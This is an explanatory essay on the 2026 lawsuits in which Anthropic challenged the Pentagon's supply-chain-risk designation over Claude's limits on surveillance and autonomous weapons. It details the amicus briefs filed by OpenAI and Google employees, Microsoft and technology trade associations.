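# The tech firms, AI researchers and theologians who backed Anthropic against the Pentagon in 2026

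## The dispute, the two lawsuits and the part outsiders could play

In 2026, technology companies, AI researchers, Catholic theologians and civil-liberties groups went to court to support Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, in its dispute with the Pentagon. Daniel Dobrygowski (2026) called them an "otherwise unlikely coalition of giant tech platforms, AI researchers, theologians, and tech advocates" in *Silicon Valley's Moral Posturing Is an AI Power Play*, an April essay mostly critical of moralizing tech executives. After Anthropic refused to permit the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without meaningful human oversight, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. This is a formal finding that a supplier's products endanger national-security systems, and it allows the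 Pentagon to exclude those products.

The supporters were less organized than the word "coalition" suggests. They had no joint organization or common platform. Each group filed its own amicus brief, a written argument meant to inform the court from someone who is not a party to the case, and the groups did not all want the same thing. *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic’s Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026) goes through the March filings one by one and reports that Microsoft wanted a pause and a negotiated settlement, while the Catholic theologians wanted to applaud Anthropic's ethical stance. The court docket does show one link between groups, since Microsoft and a group of industry trade associations used some of the same lawyers.

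### The contract dispute

The government had been using Claude for about a year before the two restrictions became a problem. Defense and intelligence agencies started using it in November 2024 through a partnership with the contractor Palantir, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon (the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War) adopted Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers with looser rules than the commercial product. By January 2026 those rules permitted analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

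Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these two restrictions, often called its "red lines," on Pentagon systems and could not see what users there typed. For a while, nobody at the Pentagon seems to have minded the restrictions. While they were in force, its security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 its AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

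The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted a contract term letting it and its contractors use Claude for "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its remaining limits but kept two. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy in a memorandum ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services.

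Anthropic's main argument was about reliability. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, spent the winter exchanging emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare dependably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. The company also worried that Claude, if used for surveillance, might collect far more information about Americans than its user intended and so accidentally violate civil-liberties laws. In an email of January 15, Amodei said the limits reflected knowledge of how Anthropic's models behave and fail, and denied that he was second-guessing how the military runs its operations.

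Anthropic also objected on principle. It told the court that giving up the two restrictions would contradict its founding purpose, and in a long public essay that January, Amodei called for "bright red lines" against "AI-enabled totalitarianism." A sufficiently dependable model would answer the reliability objection, at least for weapons, but not the objection from principle. Better engineering might make that objection more pressing, since a model that is very good at surveillance is more useful to a government that wants to abuse it.

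"Mass surveillance" has no particular meaning in American law, Brookings fellow Stephanie Pell said in the institution's podcast episode *Does the Anthropic–Pentagon feud mean the end of responsible AI?* (2026). The laws that limit spying on Americans do not stop agencies from buying location data and other records from commercial data brokers. Based on press reports, Pell thought AI analysis of such data was a large part of what worried Amodei. If she is right, "all lawful uses" offered no protection against this, because the purchases are already lawful.

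The Pentagon replied that a vendor does not get to tell the military what it may do within the law. As an example of what he feared, Michael said Anthropic's leaders told officials at a meeting on December 4, 2025 that they would have to call the company in real time to get permission for an exception to a red line. Anthropic denied wanting any say over operations, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if the terms did not suit it.

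Hegseth met Amodei in person on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said that other vendors had never raised such concerns. He said that if Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses by 5:00 p.m. on February 27, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and prevent it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. He also said the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

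Amodei refused on February 26. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) listed the defense work that Claude already did, such as intelligence analysis, and accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he wrote that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do," and that the company could not "in good conscience" agree to the Pentagon's terms. He called Hegseth's two threats "inherently contradictory." They are hard to reconcile, since one treated Claude as too dangerous for the department to keep using and the other treated it as essential.

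At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline had run out, President Donald Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and agencies in a similar position. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the supply-chain-risk designation. He also announced a much broader ban, saying that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, that covered a defense contractor whose customer-service chatbot ran on Claude. The government's lawyer conceded in court on March 24 that this ban had no legal effect. Until then, many companies had to guess at its effect, and several of the briefs came from them or their trade associations.

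Accounts of the dispute give different dates for the designation because the paperwork followed the announcement. Michael's four-page risk memorandum is dated March 2. Hegseth's formal determination and his two letters to Anthropic, one for each statute he used, are dated March 3, and Anthropic received the letters on March 4. That morning Michael was still sending Amodei contract language, commenting, "I think we are very close here." The next day, Amodei (2026) announced in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the company would sue. He also argued that the letter applied only to Claude's use as a direct part of Pentagon contracts and did not affect the vast majority of customers.

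Hours after the break with Anthropic, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and a direct rival, announced its own agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon. It is still unclear how different its terms were. Valerie Wirtschafter, another fellow at Brookings, said that they looked fairly similar to what Anthropic had wanted, but that some people thought them a good deal softer. In an internal memo that leaked to the press, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater." OpenAI faced a public backlash, downloads of Claude rose sharply, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the timing had looked "opportunistic and sloppy." Microsoft, one of Anthropic's supporters, cited the deal as a reason to think that the Pentagon and Anthropic could still settle.

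### Two statutes, two courts

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because Hegseth had invoked two laws, and challenges under one of them have to go to the federal appeals court in Washington, as the legal journalist Roger Parloff explained in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

The older law is 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (Section 3252). Congress passed it out of concern that a globalized information-technology industry had left the Pentagon's networks open to attack. It lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from national-security systems, such as those used in intelligence, military command or weapons. It covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage such a system, secretly add unwanted functions, or otherwise subvert it. Before excluding anyone, the Secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that "less intrusive measures are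 not reasonably available," and notify committees of Congress. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the statute that would let the Secretary shut a company out of other agencies, or make defense contractors drop it from work unrelated to those systems.

The other law is 41 U.S.C. § 4713, or Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Hegseth used it to bar Anthropic from providing goods or services to the Pentagon, relying on its shortened procedure for urgent national-security cases. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026), the Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems, and forbade other contractors to use Anthropic as a subcontractor on Pentagon work. Those contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers. Anthropic's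 *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) argues that the case did not qualify for the shortened procedure and that Congress had aimed the statute at intentional sabotage by hostile actors. It does not dispute that the Pentagon may choose its own contractors.

Hickey (2026) noted in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a company the government excludes under the 2018 act has 60 days from the notice to petition the appeals court. Anthropic's petition became the D.C. case, which concerned only the Section 4713 designation. The California case, before Judge Lin in the federal district court in San Francisco, was broader. Anthropic sued the Pentagon and many other agencies, and challenged Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 designation. Its claims included First Amendment retaliation (government punishment of a person or company for protected speech) and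 denial of due process, meaning that it had no notice and no chance to respond before it was penalized.

Anthropic therefore had to win in both courts, because the San Francisco court could not lift the Section 4713 designation. Anyone who wanted to help with both designations had to file in both courts, and many did. Microsoft, the biggest company among the supporters, filed only in California.

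### What an amicus brief can do

An amicus has no claim of its own in the case and cannot add any, call witnesses or appeal if its side loses. It rarely gets to speak at a hearing. For the May 19 argument in the D.C. case, the judges gave each side 15 minutes and one lawyer, which left no time for amici. Judges can ignore a brief, and they don't count briefs as votes, although press coverage of a lopsided list can make it look as if they do.

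An amicus can tell judges things that the parties are badly placed to tell them, such as how an order is affecting other businesses or how practitioners in a field understand a technical risk. This is most useful at the emergency stage, because a judge deciding whether to block a government action before the case is over must consider the public interest as well as the harm to the company that is suing. Anthropic was not a neutral witness on the public interest.

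The federal courts of appeals require disclosures because a party could easily use a friendly group to make its own arguments. Under Rule 29 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, a private amicus must explain its interest in the case. It must also state whether a party's lawyers wrote any of the brief, whether a party or its lawyers contributed money toward preparing or submitting it, and whether anyone else outside the amicus, its members and its own lawyers did so. The funding disclosures cover only money for that brief, so an amicus can truthfully report no such contributions while selling Anthropic's products or holding a stake in the company. Its statement of interest is a better source on what it stood to gain or lose from the outcome.

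The same rule caps an amicus brief at half the length of a party's main brief. In April the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology filed a brief of 6,496 words, just under the limit, while Anthropic's had 12,890. The rule also requires the parties' consent or the court's permission. Industry Trade Associations (2026) filed a "consent" brief in the D.C. case. Permission is usually easy to get, but the D.C. judges rejected a one-page brief from an individual, James Lakner, and a late one from a group called the Human Flag Association. Federal trial courts have no equivalent national rule, so Judge Lin had discretion over the California briefs.

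### The order of March 12 and the filing rounds

The first two amicus motions reached Judge Lin on March 9, the day Anthropic sued, and three more had arrived by March 11. *Order re Amicus Curiae Briefs* (Lin, 2026) granted all five on March 12 and let anyone else file an amicus brief on the preliminary injunction without first asking permission. Anthropic's supporters had until 5:00 p.m. the next day to file, and its opponents had until 5:00 p.m. on March 17. Lin also told the parties to answer the amici inside their own briefs, which kept the outside arguments from becoming a separate round of litigation.

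*Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, an entry in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's online archive of court cases, shows who filed the first five briefs. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed on March 9, as did a set of free-speech and technology groups led by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression. Microsoft filed on March 10, as did former secretaries of the armed services and retired senior officers. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein filed on March 11. The theologians, the trade associations, former national-security officials, a group of investors and a union of government employees filed on March 13, as did the Abolitionist Law Center and its partners, who supported neither side.

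Over the following months supporters filed in four rounds, two in each court.

| Round | What the court had to decide | When supporters filed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, California case | Preliminary injunction: whether to block the government's actions while the case continued | March 9–13 | Lin granted it on March 26 |
| March, D.C. case | Stay: whether to suspend the Section 4713 designation for a time | March 12–17 | The court refused it on April 8 |
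| April, D.C. case | Merits: whether the Section 4713 designation was lawful | April 22 | The court ruled against Anthropic, 2–1, on September 25 |
| June, California case | Summary judgment: a final ruling on the written record, without a trial | June | Lin ruled for Anthropic on most claims on August 27 |

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the D.C. case, and the request was still pending in mid-November.

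The rounds of supporting briefs in D.C. are easier to count, using the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges admitted twelve briefs from March. On April 22, supporters filed versions of all twelve again, along with three new briefs from the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation, the Faith Family Technology Network, and former defense secretary Leon Panetta with the Institute for Security and Technology. The government received only one supporting brief, which Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed on April 23. Those who filed again in California in June included 38 AI employees, several trade associations and 149 former judges.

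These totals overstate how much new argument the courts received. The brief from the OpenAI and Google employees was 3,282 words long in the D.C. case in March and again in April, and the one from ACT | The App Association, a software developers' group, was 2,103 words long both times.

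## Employees of OpenAI and Google

Anthropic sued on March 9. Hours later, 37 employees of its two main rivals, OpenAI and Google, asked Judge Lin for permission to file a brief supporting Anthropic. They signed in their personal capacities and named their employers to show where their knowledge came from. This was delicate for the OpenAI signers because their company had announced its own Pentagon agreement ten days earlier. By March 9, staff at both companies had been organizing for almost two weeks.

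### The February letters

The best-known of their open letters, "We Will Not Be Divided," appeared in the last week of February, before Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic expired. The signers believed that the Pentagon was asking Google and OpenAI for what Anthropic had refused, and using each company's fear that the other would give in. That strategy, they wrote, "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026). They asked their executives to stand together and keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. OpenAI announced its deal with the Pentagon within days, though Sam Altman had told his staff that it would include the same limits Anthropic wanted.

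Press reports give very different totals for this letter because people kept signing it. On the afternoon of February 26, Axios counted more than 160 signers from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI. By February 28 there were 666, with 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI, according to the blog post *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (Mr Branding, 2026). *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reported nearly 900 by March 10. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* put the total at almost a thousand. The organizers, who said they had no ties to any AI company or political group, verified the signatures but let people stay anonymous in public, so outsiders can't check the full count.

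These numbers were large for a protest that had begun a few days earlier, but they were small shares of the two workforces. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had nearly 200,000 employees and OpenAI probably had fewer than 10,000, so the February 28 figures amount to about 0.3 percent of Alphabet's workforce and about 1 percent or more of OpenAI's. Most Alphabet employees do not build AI models, and the percentage would be higher among those who do.

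Google's AI staff also wrote privately to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist and a co-leader of its Gemini models. Alexander Matt Turner, a research scientist at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, drafted the petition and later described the campaign in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). The signers asked Dean to do everything in his power to stop any deal that crossed "these basic red lines" by allowing Gemini to be used for surveillance of American citizens or for autonomous weapons without human oversight. Turner says the petition collected about 250 signatures in a day or two. The New York Times had reported more than 100, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance*, probably based on an earlier count.

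The petition covered only Americans because Anthropic's restriction did. In a footnote, the petitioners told Dean that many of them opposed warrantless surveillance of anyone in the world, and that they had left this out to improve their chances. Turner has since called the omission a mistake.

A third letter, posted on February 27 by unions and activist groups representing workers at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, made broader demands. It called on the companies to refuse the Pentagon's terms and to disclose their contracts with immigration agencies, as Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026). Google's management and Pentagon officials both remembered an earlier protest of this kind. In 2018, thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and Google decided not to renew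 the contract.

### Who signed the brief

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, put the brief together, and Nicole Schneidman, Deana El-Mallawany and Ori Lev, three lawyers from its AI for Democracy Action Lab, represented the signers. Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach* (2026) describes the brief as part of a campaign "in court and in Congress." The organization had also joined former defense officials in a letter urging Congress to investigate, and several of those officials filed their own brief in the case.

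News reports disagree about the number of signers. Nolan and Zeff (2026), the latter in *OpenAI and Google Workers File Amicus Brief in Support of Anthropic*, wrote "more than 30." Lima-Strong and Hendrix wrote "nearly 50" two weeks later. The right number for the March 9 filing is 37, which MLex's *OpenAI, Google workers back Anthropic's US challenge to risk designation* also gives. Pascal's Chatbot Q&As' *Google & OpenAI employees*, a ChatGPT-written summary of the brief, lists 19 people from OpenAI and 18 from Google by name, and Turner independently gives 18 for Google. When AI employees filed again in California in June, there were 38 of them, so "nearly 50" fits neither filing. It could refer to the brief filed in the D.C. case on March 13, whose docket entry gives no number, or it could be a mistake.

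Dean was the best-known signer. The others from Google included Edward Grefenstette, a director of research at Google DeepMind, and the research scientists Michael Dennis and Alexander Irpan. The OpenAI signers included researchers and engineers such as Leo Gao, Pamela Mishkin, Roman Novak and Gabriel Wu, but no executive of Dean's rank. At least four of the 37 signers worked in sales, community or product roles. The group's expertise was in how AI models work, and no signer had a job title related to weapons or military targeting.

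Turner recruited eight of the 18 Google signers, including Dean, and says the number was low because the effort was impromptu. So 37 is a poor measure of how many people at the two companies agreed. The open letter is a better measure, although signing it anonymously was much less risky than putting a name and employer on a public court document.

Dean had publicly opposed autonomous weapons since at least 2018, when he signed a pledge to "neither participate in nor support" their development, manufacture, trade or use. His signature in March was consistent with that position. Supporting a competitor was still a risk, because Google was negotiating with the Pentagon and had kept quiet in public about the dispute.

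### What "personal capacity" could and could not do

The signers filed their brief as "Employees of OpenAI and Google in Their Personal Capacities," so it did not commit OpenAI or Google to anything, and a judge could not treat it as either company's position. Neither company immediately responded to Zeff's request for comment.

On March 18 the New York Times reported, in a passage that Turner reproduces, that the Google signatures had added to some officials' doubts about relying on the company. A former official said the brief had reminded them of the 2018 protests, and that some in the administration worried Google might agree to broad military use of its AI and then back out again. Turner takes some credit for this hesitation, but the only evidence for it is the account of one anonymous former official. Any effect was short-lived, since Google signed a deal about six weeks later.

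Google competes with Anthropic but has also invested in it, so "rivals" is a slightly misleading word for the Google half of the group. Anthropic's corporate disclosure statement, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists among the first papers in the case, names Google as an affiliate. Google employees who held Google shares therefore had a small indirect interest in Anthropic doing well. The OpenAI employees had no such link, and their company stood to gain if the government drove Anthropic out of defense work, so their support carries more weight.

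### The arguments about the punishment

Three of the brief's main arguments concern what the Pentagon did to Anthropic and do not depend on whether Claude can be trusted with a weapon.

The employees' simplest argument was that if the Pentagon disliked Anthropic's terms, it could have canceled the contract and bought from another AI company. They called the designation "an improper and arbitrary use of power," according to Business Today's *OpenAI and Google employees defend Anthropic in lawsuit against U.S government* (2026). Anthropic's own lawyers could have made this argument, since it requires no technical training, but the signers worked for the companies that the Pentagon would have turned to. OpenAI's agreement had already shown that the Pentagon could find a replacement within hours. That is a problem for the government, given the condition in Section 3252 about less intrusive measures.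 The argument has a gap, though, because canceling Anthropic's contract would not have removed Claude from products that other contractors sold to the Pentagon. An official who sincerely thought Claude dangerous would have wanted to go further.

The employees also warned that the punishment would "chill open deliberation in our field" about the risks and benefits of AI. Researchers at competing companies learn from one another's public statements about what their models can't do. If a company can lose its government business and much of its other business for stating a limit publicly, its competitors have a reason to keep their own doubts private. The Decoder's *Microsoft and rival AI researchers unite to back Anthropic* quotes the employees as writing that the government reduces the industry's ability to find solutions "by silencing one lab."

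The signers could speak about intimidation almost firsthand, since they were among the people the government might intimidate. But they did not seem very intimidated, as they had just filed a brief and hundreds of their colleagues had signed a letter. Turner's account gives some support to both views. He posted criticism of the Pentagon's demands in a Google DeepMind discussion channel and got more than 125 approving reactions. But most of the senior people he asked to act declined, including prominent academics with long records of campaigning against autonomous weapons. He thinks fear of the Trump administration was part of the reason, though he is guessing about other people's motives. In memos to Google's legal department, he urged the company to file its own brief, arguing that the government could threaten Google with the same label in any later negotiation, but Google did not file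 one.

The employees' third argument was that punishing a leading American AI company "will undoubtedly have consequences" for the country's industrial and scientific competitiveness. This is the weakest of the three arguments. "Undoubtedly" is a strong word for a forecast when the size of the damage depended on things nobody knew in March, such as how long the designation would last and how many customers would leave. The narrower claim that unpredictable penalties make it riskier to build an AI business in the United States is easier to accept, though trade associations and investors could quantify that risk better than research scientists could.

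### The technical case for the two restrictions

Protect Democracy highlighted a passage of the brief about the technology. In it, the signers wrote that even the best current models "cannot safely or reliably handle" lethal targeting without a human in control, and that nobody should be able to use them for mass surveillance of Americans. They compared these uses to riding a child's tricycle on an interstate highway, as something that is physically possible but should not be allowed.

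On weapons, the employees argued that AI models become less reliable in conditions unlike those they learned from. A battlefield is full of such conditions, some of them created by an enemy trying to fool the system. Models also hallucinate, producing false statements that look just like their true ones. In targeting, the most serious error is mistaking a civilian for a combatant, and the employees said current models cannot reliably tell the two apart. An operator can't easily catch such errors by checking the model's reasoning, because even the people who build these systems do not fully understand how they reach a decision. Unlike mistakes in most uses of AI, a mistaken killing cannot be corrected afterwards. The employees also argued that when the machine makes the decision, it becomes unclear which person is responsible.

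Some of this is well established, and irreversibility needs no proof. Researchers have repeatedly documented hallucination, failures in unfamiliar conditions and the opacity of large models, and the signers worked with these problems every day. The claim that models cannot reliably distinguish combatants from civilians concerns a particular military task, so establishing it would require error rates from realistic tests and a comparison with soldiers, who also kill civilians by mistake. The argument, as Pascal's Chatbot Q&As and the press reported it, relies on the general weaknesses of AI models and includes no such tests. It is an informed inference by people who know the models well and probably had little access to military data.

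Anthropic supported its motion with sworn declarations from Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, and other company officials. The employees' amicus brief was unsworn argument, which is not legal evidence and is not subject to cross-examination. But the employees could corroborate Anthropic's account of its product's limits, for which the court would otherwise have had only the company's word.

Some people with military experience shared the employees' opinion. That week in February, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who directed Project Maven, wrote that no large language model in its current form should be considered for "a fully lethal autonomous weapon system," Bloomberg reported. Shanahan had led the program that Google's employees protested against in 2018, so his view is unlikely to have come from a general dislike of military AI.

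The employees used the word "current" in both statements, so they were judging the models of early 2026. Better models could weaken their points about hallucination and unfamiliar conditions. Their points about irreversible mistakes and responsibility would remain, but would count for less if a system made fewer mistakes than people do. This part of the brief therefore supports a restriction for now, to be reviewed as the technology changes, rather than a permanent ban.

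The employees' main worry about mass surveillance was that AI would be good at it. The tricycle comparison does not really fit this worry, because a tricycle is dangerous on a highway when it is too weak for the job. Cameras, phone-location records, payment data, social connections and commercial data brokers' files already exist, mostly in separate places, and combining them for a whole population used to take far too much labor. AI could join them into a single picture of what people are doing, updated in real time.

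The signers also described a "panopticon effect," named after the prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching them. They argued that people change their behavior once they know a surveillance system exists, even if no official ever misuses it. In one of their examples, the press becomes a little less free because a journalist "thinks twice before calling a source inside the military," knowing the government might log the call and match it with other records.

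The first half of this argument is within the signers' expertise, since engineers at Google and OpenAI can judge whether AI makes it practical to combine data on that scale. The second half is a plausible claim about human psychology and democratic life, and free-speech lawyers have made similar arguments about surveillance for decades, but building language models does not qualify the signers to judge how strong the effect is. The conclusion that AI companies should not make the capability available at all is a political judgment, which the signers were entitled to make as citizens.

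The employees argued that a private company should impose these limits because no federal law adequately controls either use, and "in the absence of public law" the conditions that developers set are "a vital safeguard" against catastrophic misuse. They did not insist on Anthropic's method, and wrote that there are "various ways to establish these guardrails." That wording allowed for legislation, and people whose own employer said it had secured similar protections by other means could also accept it.

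The brief's technical points do not fully answer the Pentagon's objection. An official could accept all of them and still maintain that the military, which answers to elected leaders, should decide when a weapon is reliable enough to use. The points do more to weaken the government's case for the designation itself, because a restriction is harder to see as a sign of planned sabotage when experts at competing companies share the supplier's stated reasons for it.

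### What the employees did next

The employees took the same arguments to the appeals court in Washington. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, they gave notice on March 12 and filed their brief with the parties' consent the next morning, in time for the decision on the stay. The judges refused the stay. The employees filed another brief on April 22 for the main decision, and its identical length suggests that the text was much the same. Their June brief in California concentrated on weapons. Briseño (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Google Workers Back Anthropic In DOD Usage Feud* that the employees described the risks of autonomous lethal systems without human oversight, in support of Anthropic's claim that the government had acted arbitrarily.

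Signers at Google also tried to stop the company from accepting the terms that Anthropic had refused. Turner spent part of March writing a 25-page proposal for contract language. It would have required human control over each use of force by a system that selects its own targets, except for defenses that shoot down incoming munitions. It would also have barred the use of Google's AI to turn bulk data into profiles of people who were not already under investigation. A neutral auditor would have checked compliance. The proposal's wording was much more precise than "mass surveillance" and "autonomous weapons," the phrases over which Anthropic and the Pentagon had fallen out.

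Turner had lunch with Dean on March 17 and suggested that Dean lead a body to review military contracts, but Dean did not take up the idea. On April 1 Turner sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who referred it to senior policy staff. By Turner's account, it did not advance beyond them. He admits that readers cannot verify his descriptions of private conversations, and he had by then fallen out with the company over the outcome.

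In late April, Google employees wrote to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to refuse all classified military work because it could involve harmful uses without their knowledge. ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* reports more than 560 signers, including over 20 directors, vice presidents and senior DeepMind researchers, and Turner puts the final number at over 600. Turner signed the letter, although he thought refusing all classified work was the wrong limit to set. Within days, news broke that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose."

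Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics work at OpenAI, had resigned in March over the company's agreement. She did not sign the brief. Dean stayed at Google after its deal, but Turner left and knew of only one other person who was leaving because of it, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for the Android operating system.

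## Microsoft and the technology trade associations

The OpenAI and Google employees filed their brief on March 9 as individuals. The next day, Microsoft asked Judge Lin to accept a brief in the company's own name, and no other large technology company did so that month. Four trade associations followed on March 13, as did a group that represents small software developers. These supporters wrote mainly about contracts, costs and deadlines, and much less about surveillance and weapons. The four associations expressly declined to judge Anthropic's restrictions.

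### Microsoft's request for a pause

Microsoft (2026) supported Anthropic's request for a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that keeps things as they are until a judge can hear both sides properly. The order would have stopped the Pentagon from applying the Section 3252 designation to existing contracts, including those for Microsoft products that use Claude. Microsoft did not ask Lin to declare the designation unlawful.

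Microsoft argued only about the balance of harms and the public interest, not about whether Anthropic was likely to win, so it could support Anthropic's motion without defending Anthropic's conduct or attacking Hegseth's motives.

Lin held a 21-minute video conference the same afternoon and scheduled a March 24 hearing on a preliminary injunction, which would last longer than a pause. Microsoft, whose argument for a pause applied equally well to an injunction, filed again on March 13, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's copy of the docket.

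Microsoft's main objection was that Trump and Hegseth had given the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude, while the formal designation took effect immediately and gave contractors no such period. An Army office that used Claude directly could continue until about the end of August. But a company that sold the Army a search tool for intelligence reports, and used Claude to summarize the results, would have to start rebuilding the tool at once. It would need to find every part that relied on Claude, substitute another model, test the result and check that the tool still met the contract. If no other model could do the job, the company would have to ask the Pentagon to change the contract or grant a waiver.

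The company would not get that money back if Anthropic later won. Soldiers who used the tool would lose it or receive a rushed replacement, while colleagues with direct access to Claude would keep using it. Microsoft warned that the rush "could potentially hamper U.S. warfighters at a critical point in time." It also thought contractors' reviews of their own products could delay all Pentagon purchases of information technology for the systems the statute covers.

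This is the best argument in the brief, because the Pentagon had accepted its premise by giving itself six more months to use Claude directly. That delay is hard to explain if Claude was so dangerous that contractors had to remove it at once. But the argument only supports giving contractors more time, and the Pentagon could have answered it by granting them the same six months.

The Pentagon had already done something like that on paper. On March 6 its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered Pentagon offices and contractors to certify within 180 days, by September 2, that they had complied with the ban. The trade associations mentioned her memorandum, though Microsoft did not, and by April they were reporting that Pentagon officials wanted contractors to start complying "within days or weeks." If so, contractors had far less time in practice than the memorandum allowed. The associations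 named no contractor and attached no letter from an official, so a judge could not check how common these demands were.

Microsoft also wanted a pause because of the harm to the rest of the technology industry. It pointed out that the government had publicly issued only one comparable finding, against Acronis, a foreign software company, and none against an American one. Technology companies build their products out of other companies' products. If the government can suddenly exclude a component it has accepted for years, Microsoft argued, every company has to allow for that risk when it chooses partners, and some may stop selling to the government. Contractors also didn't know whether they could still use Claude for tasks incidental to a Pentagon contract, or whether other agencies would interpret the designation the same way.

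Microsoft predicted "broad negative ramifications for the entire technology sector" but gave no figures, not even for its own costs or the number of its contracts affected. It had only a day after Anthropic sued to prepare the brief, and some of this information was probably confidential. Without figures, the prediction about the whole industry is harder to assess than the immediate expense of reviewing contracts, which is easy to believe.

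Microsoft's remaining reason, which it considered the most important, was that a pause would give Anthropic and the Pentagon a chance to settle. It wrote that the two sides "appear to agree on core issues," citing as its main evidence that OpenAI had just negotiated terms with the Pentagon on the same subjects. Emil Michael's "very close" email to Amodei, sent six days before Microsoft filed, suggests that this optimism was reasonable. But months of negotiation had not settled whether a supplier may limit lawful military uses at all. Lin granted a pause in March, and President Trump said in April that a deal was "possible," but the parties had not settled when the two courts issued their final rulings in August and September.

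### What Microsoft said about surveillance and war

Microsoft wrote that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or to "put the country in a position where autonomous machines could independently start a war." News reports quoted this statement widely, and some presented it as agreement with Anthropic. Microsoft's wording is close to Anthropic's on surveillance but much narrower on weapons. A drone that chose and killed its own targets in a war that people had started would violate Anthropic's restriction but not Microsoft's principle.

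Microsoft also did not say that a supplier should be able to enforce such limits, which Anthropic wanted in its contract. Microsoft described its position as "consistent with the law" and said that the government acknowledged this. If the law already forbids these uses, a contract that permits "all lawful uses" does not permit them, so Microsoft could have accepted the Pentagon's term without contradicting its brief. Microsoft did not discuss harder cases, such as AI analysis of purchased location data.

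The wording suited Microsoft's aim of persuading the judge that there was "substantial common ground" and that a settlement was therefore possible. A statement both sides could accept served that aim better than a defense of Anthropic's terms. But Microsoft could have made its case about deadlines without mentioning surveillance or weapons, and as a major military supplier it had good commercial reasons to avoid both subjects. Its decision to raise them is modest evidence that it had some sympathy with Anthropic's concerns.

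### The trade associations in March

The four associations that filed jointly on March 13 represent hundreds of companies. TechNet is a network of technology executives with more than 100 member companies. The Software and Information Industry Association has nearly 400 members, from cloud providers to digital publishers. The Computer and Communications Industry Association represents internet and communications companies with more than 1.6 million employees. The Information Technology Industry Council lobbies for large technology companies around the world. In a joint statement, the four described themselves as representing "the entire technology sector," a slight exaggeration, since other industry groups filed separately.

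They had tried to prevent the lawsuit. On March 4, three of the four joined the Business Software Alliance, another trade group, in a letter urging Trump to rely on the normal procurement process. The associations also wanted the Pentagon to consult the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body that Congress created in 2018 to assess threats of this kind. The council's work had led to only three exclusion orders, all against Acronis and an affiliate. The Pentagon issued two of them on March 10, the day Microsoft filed, which probably explains why Microsoft counted only one.

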